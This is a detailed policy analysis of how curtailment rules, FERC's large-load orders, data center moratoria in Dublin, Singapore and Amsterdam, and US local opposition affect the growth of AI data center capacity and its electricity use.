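A grid has to meet the year's highest demand, so most of the time it has power plants and lines to spare. A customer that cuts its use during peak hours adds little or nothing to that peak. Curtailment rules are meant to take advantage of the spare capacity by requiring customers to make these cuts or paying them to do so.

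Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, sets curtailment rules for customers of 75 MW or more. If such a customer connects after 2025, its utility must be able to cut it off remotely during an emergency in which ERCOT orders outages. ERCOT can also tell large customers with substantial backup generators to switch to them, or to reduce their load, before it cuts off other customers. The law also creates a voluntary program in which large customers compete to be paid for reducing demand, with at least a day's notice.

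These duties should rarely interrupt an AI data center. The worst grid emergency in Texas's recent history, in February 2021, caused outages for about three days, or 0.8 percent of the year. A campus with enough backup generation could keep computing through such an outage. The law probably slows construction very little, and it could make Texas regulators more willing to connect large loads, since they can disconnect those loads before homes.

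There is little evidence on how the duties work in practice. Most of the 5.9 GW of large load that ERCOT had seen running by April 2026 was probably connected too early for the remote cutoff to apply. Senate Bill 6 also screens projects much as Ohio does, by requiring a study fee of at least $100,000 and proof of site control, but the Texas queue still doubled in the first half of 2026. This may be partly because the Texas commission needed time to write the detailed rules. Another likely reason is that a $100,000 fee deters few developers by itself. In Ohio, developers who paid the same fee also faced a 12-year contract and heavy collateral within months.

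### How much load could existing grids take?

Texas requires large customers to be flexible without promising them an earlier connection in return. The best-known estimate of what such an exchange could achieve is in *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., Duke University, 2025). *Rethinking Load Growth* uses hourly records from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that together serve about 95 percent of US peak demand.

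Their method is simple. They assume that each grid can serve, in any hour, as much as the highest demand it has already met in that season. They add a constant new load and cut it back whenever the total would exceed that peak. If *K* is the peak, *D* is existing demand in a given hour and *L* is the new load, the curtailment rate *r* is

*r* = (sum over all hours of *D* + *L* − *K*, where positive) / (8,760 × *L*)

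They then increase *L* until *r* reaches a chosen limit. Suppose a 500 MW campus joins a grid with a peak of 10,000 MW, and existing demand exceeds 9,500 MW in 60 hours of the year, by 180 MW on average. The campus gives up 60 × 180 = 10,800 megawatt-hours that year, about 0.25 percent of the 4.38 million it could have used.

Norris and colleagues found room for 76 GW of new load across the country, about a tenth of the current national peak, at a curtailment rate of 0.25 percent. The figure rises to 98 GW at 0.5 percent and 126 GW at 1 percent. A rate of 0.25 percent is equivalent to shutting off the new load completely for about 22 hours a year, but most of the cuts would be partial. They would be spread over about 85 hours a year and last 1.7 hours on average, and the new load could keep at least half of its power in nearly 90 percent of those hours.

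Seventy-six gigawatts is two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for all AI data centers in the world at the end of 2025. However, it is an estimate of spare generation, and Norris and colleagues did not model whether power lines could deliver it to a particular site. In central Ohio line capacity is the limit, so a campus there could not count on its share of the 76 GW. A flexible campus can sometimes relieve overloaded lines too, because they also overload during only a few hours, but showing that it would requires a study of the local network.

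A second reason for caution is that the study treats past peaks as a safe level of demand, while PJM's last two auctions failed to buy the reserves it wants for future peaks. At a curtailment rate of 0.5 percent, the study finds room for 18 GW of new load in PJM, about a quarter of the growth in data center demand that PJM thinks possible by 2038. Flexibility could bring the first of those data centers online earlier, but most of the rest would still need new power plants.

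### A trial with 256 chips in Phoenix

AI companies' ability to cut their electricity demand on request depends partly on software. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) reports a test at an Oracle data center in Phoenix that used software from the startup Emerald AI. Nvidia and the local utility also took part.

The cluster had 256 chips running a mix of training, fine-tuning and inference jobs. The researchers labeled each job by how much delay it could tolerate. Some could not slow down, while others could lose 10, 25 or up to 50 percent of their speed for a few hours. On a hot day in May 2025, the software slowed the jobs that allowed it and cut the cluster's power use by 25 percent over 15 minutes. It held that level for three hours, then returned to normal without overshooting. All the jobs stayed within their agreed limits, and the test needed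 no batteries or new hardware.

The trial shows that a mixed cluster can cut its power use by a quarter for longer than the average curtailment in the Duke study lasted. But even at a kilowatt per chip, the cluster would draw only about a quarter of a megawatt, roughly one two-thousandth of the hypothetical campus's load. The jobs were also chosen for the test, and Emerald AI sells the software and had staff who helped write the paper.

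A frontier training run is a harder case because all its chips work on one job, so the company may have to slow or pause the entire run. Even if all 22 full-load hours of curtailment in a year fell within a single 100-day run, the run would finish less than 1 percent later. If the chip time is worth $1.8 billion a year, idling the chips for 0.25 percent of the year costs about $4.5 million. Getting power even one month sooner gains the company $150 million worth of chip time, assuming that its chips are ready.

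In August 2025 Google announced agreements with the utilities Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce its machine learning workloads when electricity demand is high. It had also reduced such workloads during three grid events in Nebraska in 2024.

### What FERC ordered PJM to offer

A developer can trade flexibility for speed only if the grid operator sells a suitable service. Until recently PJM mainly sold full network service, which means it plans to meet a customer's entire demand at any time. In December 2025 FERC found that this was unfair to customers that had a power plant on site and were willing to limit how much power they took from the grid. It ordered PJM to offer three new services. *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (National Law Review, 2026) describes them and the changes FERC made in June 2026.

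A 500 MW campus with a 300 MW gas plant would have three options. It could reserve 200 MW of firm service, and PJM would plan for 200 MW instead of 500. It could also buy non-firm service, at a lower rate, for times when its own plant is down. PJM would cut that supply before it cut any firm customer's. Third, it could take non-firm power temporarily while the utility builds the upgrades, then switch automatically to full service. This last option could speed up projects the most, because the campus could start operating before the upgrades are complete.

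FERC attached conditions to protect the grid. The campus needs equipment that automatically limits its power draw, and a customer that twice fails to cut its load when told would lose access to the new services. FERC also capped the older practice of subtracting a customer's own generation from its demand to lower its transmission charges. Customers can now subtract at most 50 MW at one location, apart from some exemptions and existing contracts.

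These services have no results yet because PJM proposed to start them only in June 2029. FERC called the matter urgent and told PJM to explain whether any of them could start sooner.

### The orders to six grid operators

FERC's orders of June 18, 2026, extended the approach to all six regional grid operators under its authority. The orders cover five areas (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). FERC wants faster applications and studies, with financial commitments that grow as a project advances. It also wants operators to publish the cost of upgrades and use standard agreements under which large loads pay for them. Operators must set terms for data centers that share a site with a power plant, and offer services for customers willing to be flexible. FERC also asked for a way to study a new power plant together with the large load it will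 serve.

The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in the central plains, already lets a new power plant start supplying a nearby large load before completing the usual connection process, as long as the plant never produces more than the load's forecast demand for that hour. Little of the power then travels far, so the plant and the load need fewer grid upgrades.

According to Linklaters (2026), reports on whether each region will have enough generation were due July 20, and full replies were due August 17. Since then, FERC has rejected most of one PJM plan, and PJM's November proposal would not accept its first applications until late 2027. Wilson and Li expected the orders to shorten the backlogs in the long run but have little immediate effect, and events so far support that prediction.

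The orders also don't apply in some of the places where developers most want to build, including Texas, where ERCOT is outside FERC's usual authority, and areas served by utilities outside the six regions, such as Atlanta.

FERC's demands for quick studies and larger deposits support each other. Larger deposits discourage doubtful projects, so a utility has fewer projects to study in 60 to 90 days and fewer studies to redo because of dropouts. The deposits also protect ratepayers and make it easier for companies that can afford them to connect, and those are largely the companies that train frontier models.

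### Settings that would reduce total AI power use

A rule of this kind affects AI's total power use in two ways. It changes how much capacity connects, and how much of the time that capacity runs. If the rule increases connected capacity by a share *g* and each customer gives up a share *c* of its yearly use, the total is multiplied by

(1 + *g*) × (1 − *c*)

With *c* at 0.25 percent, the rule increases total use once it adds slightly more than 0.25 percent to capacity. Curtailment on the Duke model would add far more, so it would raise AI's power use while making the grid safer.

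To reduce data centers' total electricity use, a regulator would have to require long cuts without offering faster connection in exchange. Cutting each data center's yearly use by a tenth would lower the total by a tenth only if no additional capacity connected. The regulator would also have to restrict on-site generators, or data centers could burn gas or diesel during the cuts and compute as before.

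A tariff could reduce AI power use if it made funded projects unprofitable, but Ohio's is far too low to do that. Doubling its minimum payment would add $35 million a year to the cost of a campus whose chips cost $1.8 billion a year. A surcharge would probably need to reach several hundred million dollars a year before the largest companies built much less, though smaller developers would give up at a lower one. Utility commissions generally set rates to recover costs, so a charge that large would be hard to justify as a tariff.

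Connection rules could have a stronger effect because they can directly limit the amount of new load. A regulator could cap the megawatts it connects each year, or refuse a connection until the developer has built matching new generation, as Ireland now requires in part. The second rule would limit growth only while turbines and other equipment are scarce. FERC's October rejection of PJM's plan suggests that it also faces legal trouble in the United States.

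Any of these settings would also have to cover most of the places where developers can build. A strict rule in one state would mainly push projects into other states, and some of the developers who left AEP Ohio's queue may already have signed elsewhere. Among the rules now in force, ERCOT's Batch Zero comes closest to a cap because it allocates each project a set number of megawatts each year. But ERCOT bases those allocations on what the grid can carry, so they can rise as new transmission lines are built.

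## What happened when Dublin, Singapore and Amsterdam restricted new data centers

AEP Ohio's moratorium lasted about two years, which is too short to show what a halt does to power use. Ireland, Singapore and the Netherlands have restricted new data centers for longer, and the pressure in each case centered on one city. Their governments and regulators wanted to protect power supplies, land and climate targets, not to slow AI, and most of the buildings they turned away would probably have served ordinary cloud computing. Ireland has the best records because its statistics office publishes how much electricity data centers use each quarter.

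### Ireland's undeclared halt

Greater Dublin has about 97 percent of Ireland's data center capacity, according to the law firm Philip Lee. Until 2021, a developer could connect to the grid without its own power plant, even in a congested part of the city, if it agreed to cut its demand when asked. By mid-2021, data centers were using about 14 percent of the country's electricity, and EirGrid, the national grid operator, had raised concerns about the security of the system.

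The Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), Ireland's energy regulator, proposed limits in June 2021 but said a moratorium would not be appropriate. In November it issued a stricter version as a binding direction, as another law firm recounts in William Fry's *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections*. EirGrid and ESB Networks, which runs the local distribution lines, had to judge each application on three criteria:

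- whether the site was in a constrained part of the grid
- whether the developer could provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, at least equal to the data center's demand
- whether the data center could cut its use on request, both with and without its own generators

The grid company could process an application only if it was satisfied that the connection was consistent with the needs of the system.

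Philip Lee reports that the grid companies made virtually no new connection offers after November 2021, even though a good project could in theory meet the criteria. The CRU had not weighted the criteria, so developers could not know what would be enough. Even if a Dublin developer offered a gas plant as large as its whole demand, EirGrid could still refuse because the local lines were full. Just before Christmas, EirGrid began telling operators that it would not connect new facilities in the Dublin area until at least 2028, according to RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*.

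The congestion was real. RTÉ also reports that, according to EirGrid documents, data centers had "exhausted" the capacity of the Castlebaggot station before EirGrid finished building it. Castlebaggot is one of seven stations that feed Greater Dublin's local network. In places like that, the direction may not have been a binding limit, since scrapping it would not have added any grid capacity.

### Why electricity use kept rising

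Data centers' electricity use nearly doubled in the four years after the direction. The table gives metered use from the Central Statistics Office, with growth rates calculated from it:

| Year | Data center use (GWh) | Growth on previous year | Share of national use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | – | 5% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% | 21% |
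| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% | 23% |

All other customers together used only 3 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2021, so data centers accounted for about four fifths of the national increase. The office identifies data centers partly by searching for operators' names and examining large customers, so its figures may be slightly off, but hardly enough to change the trend.

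The growth came from contracts that EirGrid had already signed. At the time of the June 2021 proposal, it had agreed to connect data centers that would need about 1,800 MW in total, according to The Irish Times' *Future of 30 Irish data centres uncertain as regulators propose curbing development*. Data centers drew an average of about 484 MW in the last quarter of 2021 and 902 MW in the last quarter of 2025. That 418 MW increase fits easily within the 1,800 MW, even if the total included data centers already running.

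A data center takes years to use all the power it has contracted for. Suppose a developer signed a contract in October 2021 for 50 MW, about the average size at the time. If construction takes two and a half years, the data center opens in spring 2024. If customers then take four years to fill it, it reaches its full power draw in 2028, more than six years after the halt began.

*Irsko se po čtyřleté pauze znovu otevírá pro výstavbu datových center*, a Computertrends article that draws on the market-data firm DC Byte, reports that only one larger project went ahead during the halt. That is hard to reconcile with the consumption figures unless the count excludes projects that already had a contract.

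The halt may have begun to slow growth in electricity use by 2024. Annual use rose by 1,261 GWh in 2022, the largest increase on record, but by only 690 GWh in 2025. A lack of new contracts would be expected to slow growth after two or three years. But operators may also have filled their existing contracts more slowly for other reasons, and the national totals are not enough to separate the two explanations.

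Data centers can still use much more electricity under their old contracts. According to the CRU, EirGrid forecasts that contracted demand alone will raise their use from 9.4 terawatt-hours (TWh, 1,000 GWh each) in 2025 to 14.6 TWh in 2034, or 31 percent of national demand. The 2025 figure is well above the 7.7 TWh that the statistics office metered, perhaps because the two define data centers differently, so the 2034 figure may also be too high. In September, a parliamentary committee heard a newer projection that the share will reach about 35 percent by 2035 (The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026)). Under either forecast, data centers' electricity use would still be growing more than a decade after the 2021 direction.

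The lag would probably be shorter for an AI campus, because its owner wants expensive chips running as soon as possible, while a landlord who rents out space has to wait for tenants. But a halt on new connections would still allow every campus with a signed contract to open and expand. To make power use fall within a few years, a regulator would have to reduce what existing contracts allow, and the CRU has not done that.

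### The rules of December 2025

On December 12, 2025, the CRU replaced the 2021 direction with fixed conditions. A data center of 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equal to megawatts here) or more must match the full capacity of its connection with new generation or storage, either on site or on the same local part of the grid. Within six years of first taking power, it must also get at least 80 percent of its yearly electricity from additional renewable projects in Ireland. Existing wind farms and projects with state support don't count. Data centers between 1 and 10 MVA have a lighter version of the generation rule, and smaller ones are exempt from both rules.

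EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) sets out a procedure for applying these conditions. The developer must file for planning permission and meet EirGrid before it can apply for a connection. Its application must name a power plant and a set of renewable projects, each of which goes through its own connection process. If the generators already have connection offers, EirGrid expects to make the data center an offer in about seven and a half months. If they have only just applied, the data center's offer can take 18 months. The developer can accept the offer only once it has full planning permission that can no longer be challenged in court.

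The first installment of the application fee is only €7,000, so unlike Ohio's collateral, it will do little to deter speculative requests. The need to arrange a power plant and planning permission will probably deter them.

To do what the CRU asks, the hypothetical 500 MW campus would need about 580 MW of generating capacity before any credit for its renewables. This scales up EirGrid's example, in which a 30 MVA data center needs about 34.8 MW because power plants sometimes break down and so count for less than their rated capacity. If the campus ran at full power all year, 80 percent of its electricity use would be 3.5 TWh. Supplying that from wind farms that average 30 percent of their maximum output would take about 1,330 MW of capacity, or 15 percent of the onshore wind that Ireland hopes to have by 2030.

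Digital Infrastructure Ireland, an industry group, objected that on-site power plants "can double the cost of building a data centre," according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market*. That estimate looks high for a large site. Song and colleagues put construction in Dublin at $10–11 million per MW, presumably excluding chips. At the US price of about $2,500 per kilowatt for a new gas plant, the required 1.16 MW of generation would add $2.9 million per MW of data center, or a little over a quarter. Small plants cost more per kilowatt, so the estimate may be more accurate for small data centers. Financing will also raise the cost, because a plant tied to a data center can bid only for one-year capacity contracts, while other new plants can get longer ones.

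In return, Ireland requires less flexibility from data centers than before. Those that meet the generation rule are exempt from mandatory demand curtailment, though William Fry notes that the grid companies could still disconnect them in an emergency.

### Where an Irish project can still connect

The new policy is stricter for Dublin than the 2021 direction, although several law firms describe it as the end of the moratorium. Under the 2021 direction, a constrained location counted against an application but did not rule it out, as Philip Lee points out. EirGrid now rejects any application in a constrained area, and it considers the whole of Greater Dublin constrained. Site-by-site assessment therefore helps only developers who will build outside Greater Dublin.

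The grid has little spare capacity outside Dublin either. EirGrid estimates that the high-voltage network could take another 50 to 100 MW around each of Galway, Limerick and Cork, or 150 to 300 MW in total, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New data centre connection rules* (2026). Many of the suitable substations are due for refurbishment first, so new connections there are unlikely before the mid-2030s. None of these locations could supply the 500 MW campus, though EirGrid says capacity could be higher where new renewable plants connect at the same point.

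Developers seem to want far more than that. A survey by the CRU and the electricity and gas companies found 5.8 GW of potential data center demand over the next 15 years, beyond what is already under contract. That is nearly as much as Ireland's record peak demand of 6.02 GW (ESRI, 2026). Like the queues in Texas, the survey reflects what developers hope to build more than firm plans, but EirGrid's 300 MW would cover only about 5 percent of it.

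Moving data centers out of Dublin could move the grid congestion with them. An official paper quoted by The Irish Times (2026) warned that data center requests in the regions would "very likely create a constrained region wherever they seek to connect," leaving less power for housing and electric heating. The energy department replied that the newer rules prevent this because grid companies must now check local capacity first. If the rules do prevent it, they do so by turning data centers away.

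No connection under the new rules has been publicly reported so far. Even a developer who applied on May 20, 2026, the day EirGrid published its procedure, would normally wait until at least January 2027 for an offer. Developers who applied before the December decision remain under the 2021 direction, so some data centers may still connect on the older terms.

The rules may change again before anyone uses them. Three environmental groups, Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and ClientEarth, challenged the policy in court because they think it locks in fossil fuels. In the High Court in November, the CRU's lawyers denied that it had breached climate law and argued that its main role is to protect security of supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026).

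### Did Irish projects go abroad?

EirGrid had applications for a further 2,000 MW when the CRU proposed its limits in 2021. The CRU's direction blocked at most that much at the outset, and probably less, because some of the applications were surely speculative and some were for parts of Dublin where the lines could not have carried the load.

Some developers turned to gas. The CRU found that 17 planned data centers would together use as much gas as six large gas-fired power stations (The Irish Times, *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas*, 2026). It now warns that gas will be hard to source in extreme cold, so data centers are to get cheaper gas in exchange for possible interruptions. Running a data center mainly on gas with no grid connection would conflict with government policy (Arthur Cox, 2025).

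There is little evidence that the restrictions pushed data centers abroad. A lobbyist said in October that connection delays deter developers from investing in Ireland (The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026)). David Jensen, a digital sustainability consultant, told a parliamentary committee that companies would invest elsewhere if Ireland declared a moratorium (The Irish Times' *Data centre expansion 'a runaway train taking Ireland away from climate targets'* (2026)). Both claims are plausible, but neither comes with a count of projects that left. At the same hearing, Friends of the Earth said Ireland had over 700 MW of data centers in planning, so evidently many developers still want to build there.

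### Singapore and Johor

Displacement is much easier to see in Southeast Asia. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019. It is a small island that makes nearly all its electricity from imported gas, and data centers were taking a growing share of its power and land. The government replaced the pause with a quota in January 2022. Companies now compete in occasional calls for applications, and only highly efficient, low-emission designs can win, according to Philip Lee.

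Singapore has kept its quota tight. In July 2023 the government provisionally awarded about 80 MW to four operators, or 8 percent of the 1,000 MW that Song and colleagues list as operating there. In 2024 it promised at least 300 MW more. Song and colleagues put the wait for a connection at four years in Singapore and seven in Virginia, but a developer in Singapore must first win a place under the quota.

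Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had almost no data centers in 2021. By 2025 it had several hundred megawatts running, and developers had plans for several gigawatts. Land and power are cheaper in Johor, and a data center there can serve customers in Singapore with a delay of well under a millisecond.

Not all of this growth was displaced from Singapore. Most of it came after the pause, when demand for AI computing was rising everywhere, and Singapore could hardly have found room for several gigawatts under any policy. Some of those campuses might have gone to Johor anyway because it was cheaper. But the pause and the quota probably made Johor's first large projects easier to justify, and those projects brought power lines, fiber and contractors, so later ones could be built at lower cost. The restriction may have reduced Singapore's capacity without reducing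 the region's, and it could even have led to more regional building in the long run.

Johor then began to restrict data centers too. In 2024 the state created a committee to vet applications, and the committee rejected close to a third of them in its first months. In November 2025 the state stopped approving a class of facilities that officials said used too much water. So a place that takes in displaced projects can reach its own limits within a few years, although Johor had by then approved far more capacity than Singapore's quota allows.

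### Amsterdam

Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer paused new data centers for a year in July 2019 to gain control over the sector's use of land and electricity. Afterwards, they allowed growth only in designated areas and up to a limit. The national government froze permits for the largest data centers in 2022, then introduced a lasting restriction. Data centers with computing loads of 70 MW or more can now be built only at a few designated sites in the north of the country, according to Philip Lee.

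A shortage of grid capacity that affects everyone underlies these rules. Amsterdam's ten-year wait for a grid connection is tied for the longest among the eleven markets that Song and colleagues compare, and the city has paused new data centers because the grid can't take large new loads. Since January 2026, Dutch grid companies have also ranked applicants by their importance to society, putting housing, hospitals, schools and defense ahead of data centers. A data center with all its permits could still wait indefinitely. Repealing the planning rules alone would probably add little data center capacity in Amsterdam for years.

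The Dutch rules steer the largest projects to other parts of the country, but some have been cancelled. In 2022 Meta dropped its plan for a very large campus at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam, after strong political opposition. It is not publicly known whether Meta built the same capacity in another country.

### How much capacity the three cities lost

Since nobody can observe Dublin without its halt, the nearest substitute is a comparison with similar cities. The capacity figures below come from Song and colleagues:

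| Market | Operating (MW) | Planned (MW) | Planned as share of operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,000 | 237 | 24% |
| Amsterdam | 850 | 250 | 29% |
| Dublin | 1,260 | 695 | 55% |
| London | 1,290 | 1,300 | 101% |
| Frankfurt | 800 | 1,228 | 154% |

The three restricted cities have the lowest shares of the eleven markets, and the other eight are all above 100 percent. London and Frankfurt are useful comparisons because their grids are also crowded, with waits of seven years.

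If Dublin had the same ratio of planned to operating capacity as London or Frankfurt, developers would have about 1,270 to 1,930 MW planned instead of 695 MW. The same calculation for all three cities gives a total shortfall in planned capacity of roughly 2 to 3.6 GW. This probably overstates what the rules prevented. Planned capacity in London and Frankfurt includes speculative projects, while developers have little reason to announce plans in a city that will refuse them. Even without the rules, the shortage of grid capacity would have kept some projects out of Dublin and Amsterdam. The calculation also treats each city separately, so a campus that moved from Singapore to Johor counts as part of the shortfall.

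### Cloud regions and training sites

Dublin and Amsterdam attract data centers partly because they already have so many. A cloud company spreads its servers in a region across several buildings and stores customers' data in more than one, so that a fire or power failure in one doesn't interrupt service. For some data, the system must wait for a second building to confirm each change. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the round trip takes at least half a millisecond between buildings 50 km apart and at least 11 milliseconds between Dublin and Frankfurt. A database that makes thousands of such changes in sequence would slow down badly over the longer distance.

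A cloud company that needs more room in its Dublin region therefore can't simply add a building in Frankfurt. It can persuade new customers to use another region, fit more efficient servers into its existing halls, or pay a high price for space that already has a connection. All of these take time, and some demand may go unmet. Johor was unusual because it was close enough to serve as an extension of Singapore. DC Byte thinks even cloud companies' priorities are changing. In *Ireland reopens the grid for data centres*, it argues that closeness to demand no longer determines where companies build if the grid can't deliver power in time.

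A training campus has no such ties to a city. It mainly needs power and a good fiber connection for moving data and finished models. A developer who can't build such a campus near Dublin loses little by building it in Texas or Norway. After a refusal, developers should therefore be more likely to relocate a training site than a cloud site, and less likely to cancel it. Inference falls in between, since a chatbot's user won't notice 11 milliseconds of delay, but some companies and governments insist on keeping their data within the country.

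In September, the same parliamentary committee heard that new data centers designed for AI need more power than 100,000 homes, according to The Irish Times. At the household average implied by William Fry's figures, 100,000 homes steadily draw about 48 MW, and the largest AI campuses need many times more. EirGrid estimates that none of the remaining locations in Ireland could take a site of more than about 100 MW. Frontier developers had little reason to choose Dublin, Singapore or central Amsterdam even before the restrictions, so the three cases are better evidence about cloud computing than about frontier training. None of these governments has tried a halt that covered the remote, power-rich places where training campuses now go, which would be a different kind of test.

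## What counts of blocked and delayed projects in the United States measure

Local opposition in the United States has spread to many of the rural places where developers want to build large campuses. Towns and counties have refused or paused so many projects that research firms now keep running totals. Data Center Watch, which publishes the best-known total, estimates that local opponents blocked or delayed about $130 billion of projects in the first quarter of 2026. This figure is good evidence of political trouble for developers, but a poor measure of lost computing capacity because it combines delays with cancellations and counts a campus as blocked even if it moves to the next town.

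### Data Center Watch's running total

Data Center Watch is a research project run and funded by the company 10a Labs, according to Exponent (2025). Its researchers search local news, government filings, petitions and social media for organized opposition to large projects. It publishes summaries for free but sells the reports containing its recent project lists to readers who want to judge political risk. These sales give it some reason to prefer a large total.

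Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covers about two years up to March 2025. A project is "blocked" if local authorities refuse it for good or the developer withdraws it because of opposition. It is "delayed" if opposition has disrupted the schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. If a developer revives a blocked project, Data Center Watch reclassifies it as delayed. If a developer withdraws a project and proposes a similar one nearby, Data Center Watch treats the second as a new project and leaves the original as blocked, so the blocked count includes projects that moved as well as projects that were cancelled.

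The totals so far are:

| Period | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | Dozens | $156 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The 2025 values come from Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* and *Q3-Q4 2025 Update*. The latter gives the year's total as $156 billion in one place and $152 billion in another. The count of 20 projects comes from Egan of Industrial Info Resources. The 2026 figures are from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The rows can't be added together, because some periods overlap and a project delayed for a year could appear in several quarters.

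The value of blocked and delayed projects fell by almost half between the first and second quarters of 2026. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the number of opposition groups more than doubled in the first quarter, from 396 to 833. The number rose only to 843 in the second quarter, but one quarter of data is too little to show that the opposition has peaked. The average value of a project also fell, from $4.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to about $1.7 billion in early 2026.

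Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape." For example, Rogelberg reports that residents protested and petitioned against a 250 MW project in Wake County, North Carolina, but the developer, Natelli Investments, cited zoning changes that had delayed construction when it withdrew. Those changes may themselves have been a response to the protests. It is hard to say what the residents prevented without knowing whether Natelli had a customer and a date for power.

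### What became of the first sixteen projects

The first report lists every project, so readers can check what the total contains. The six blocked projects add up to $17.8 billion and the delayed ones to $46.7 billion. In each group, a single project accounts for more than half of the sum. Three of the delayed projects had no public price and add nothing to the total. A fourth, in Santa Clara, California, is counted at $79 million, the price the developer paid for the property.

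The largest project on the list was the Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia. The data center developers QTS and Compass planned to spend $24.7 billion on a site near a Civil War battlefield. The county approved the rezoning, and opponents filed at least three lawsuits. A judge dismissed one of them in October 2024, but the plaintiffs appealed, and the project was still delayed in March 2025. In July 2026 QTS abandoned it after further protests and legal challenges, according to S&P Global (2026). Opponents had delayed the project long enough to stop it, even though they had lost at the county board and in at least one court ruling.

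Local opposition can stop small projects much faster. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, Roundhouse Digital Infrastructure proposed a $100 million data center with the port authority's support. Residents worried about electricity rates and doubted the company's credibility. In June 2023 they recalled two port officials, and the new board canceled the project in July.

In Arizona, the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in Goodyear and Buckeye in May 2024, after residents objected to the height of the buildings, the noise and the strain on local resources. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project near Buckeye's airport, with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch still counts the original project as blocked, at 79 percent of its blocked total. If Tract completes the second campus, the residents will have moved the project and perhaps delayed it, but the region will have roughly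 the same capacity.

Developers revised or moved other projects on the list. DC Blox withdrew a 50 MW data center near Richmond, Virginia, then proposed a building a third of the size on land at the same site that needed no rezoning. Provident Realty Advisors withdrew from Chesterton, Indiana, in June 2024, sought approval in neighboring Burns Harbor that summer, then withdrew there too to revise the plan. By March 2025, four of the ten delayed projects had won a favorable vote from a local board or council after an earlier refusal or deferral. In Santa Clara, the favorable vote came five months later.

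The first report's blocked total therefore included some projects that should not count as cancellations and omitted one that should. Removing Tract and DC Blox from that total and adding the Digital Gateway gives about $28 billion in projects with no announced successor, or 43 percent of the full $64 billion. That share depends almost entirely on two projects, and QTS may still build the same capacity elsewhere.

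### Converting dollars to gigawatts

The first report gives both a cost and a power capacity for two projects. Province Group planned to spend $3 billion on 300 MW in Virginia, and DC Blox planned to spend $500 million on its original 50 MW. Both come to $10 billion per GW, which is close to the construction cost that Song and colleagues give for Dublin, so these figures probably exclude chips. EPRI puts the cost of a complete AI campus, including chips, at about $36 billion per GW.

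These two prices give very different meanings to the $130 billion for early 2026:

| Share of the total | Without chips | With chips |
|---|---|---|
| All $130 billion | 13 GW | 3.6 GW |
| 43%, if projects are canceled at the same rate as in the first report | 5.6 GW | 1.6 GW |

Thirteen gigawatts is more than two fifths of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI data center capacity at the end of 2025, while 3.6 GW is about an eighth. Which price to use depends on the developer. A landlord usually quotes only the cost of the buildings, because its tenants bring their own chips, while a technology company may quote the full cost, including chips. Thirteen of the first sixteen projects belonged to developers and property investors, so the price without chips is probably more accurate for most of them.

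An independent count also suggests that Data Center Watch's dollar figures exclude chips. Heatmap Pro, a research service that tracks local opposition, counts only cancellations. It attributed 25 cancellations to local opposition in 2025, up from six in 2024 and two in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Data center project cancellations quadrupled in 2025 as locals fight back* (2026). The canceled projects would have used at least 4.7 GW. If Data Center Watch's $156 billion for the same year excludes chips, it converts to 15.6 GW, and Heatmap's cancellations would be about 30 percent of everything blocked or delayed. If it includes chips, it converts to only 4.3 GW, less than Heatmap's cancellations alone. The comparison is rough because the two firms may not have found the same projects.

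Heatmap's figure is the better measure of lost capacity because it is in gigawatts and excludes delays. But it doesn't measure how much of the 4.7 GW developers built elsewhere, or how much they would have built without the opposition. Part of the increase since 2023 must also come from the growing number of proposals.

### Were these AI projects?

Data Center Watch doesn't separate AI data centers from others. In its first report, three of the sixteen projects belonged to Amazon, and press reports suggested that Google or Meta might use a fourth. All three companies train large AI models but also run ordinary cloud or internet services, and Data Center Watch doesn't say what any of these sites was for. It linked none of the sixteen to OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Most of the other developers had not named a customer, and they may not have had one, because developers often seek zoning approval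 before signing a tenant. At that stage, nobody knows whether the building will hold AI chips.

At $1.7 billion, the average disputed project in the first quarter of 2026 would draw between 50 and 170 MW, depending on whether the price includes chips. The typical project would be smaller if a few large ones raised the average. The largest AI campuses have around 1 GW of capacity. Most of the disputed projects were probably too small to train a frontier model in 2026, though many could run inference.

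Some disputes involve major AI companies. The Week's *Data centers* describes a Microsoft project in Michigan held up by local permitting, and an Oracle campus in New Mexico called Project Jupiter. After state regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply the campus, Oracle sent a notice to protect itself financially if the campus is delayed or cancelled. Such delays could affect frontier developers, but the totals don't show how often they happen.

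### Nearly 500 local bans and pauses

In October 2026, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) reported that nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or ban on data centers. In June, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) had put the number since 2023 at more than 300, most of them from 2026.

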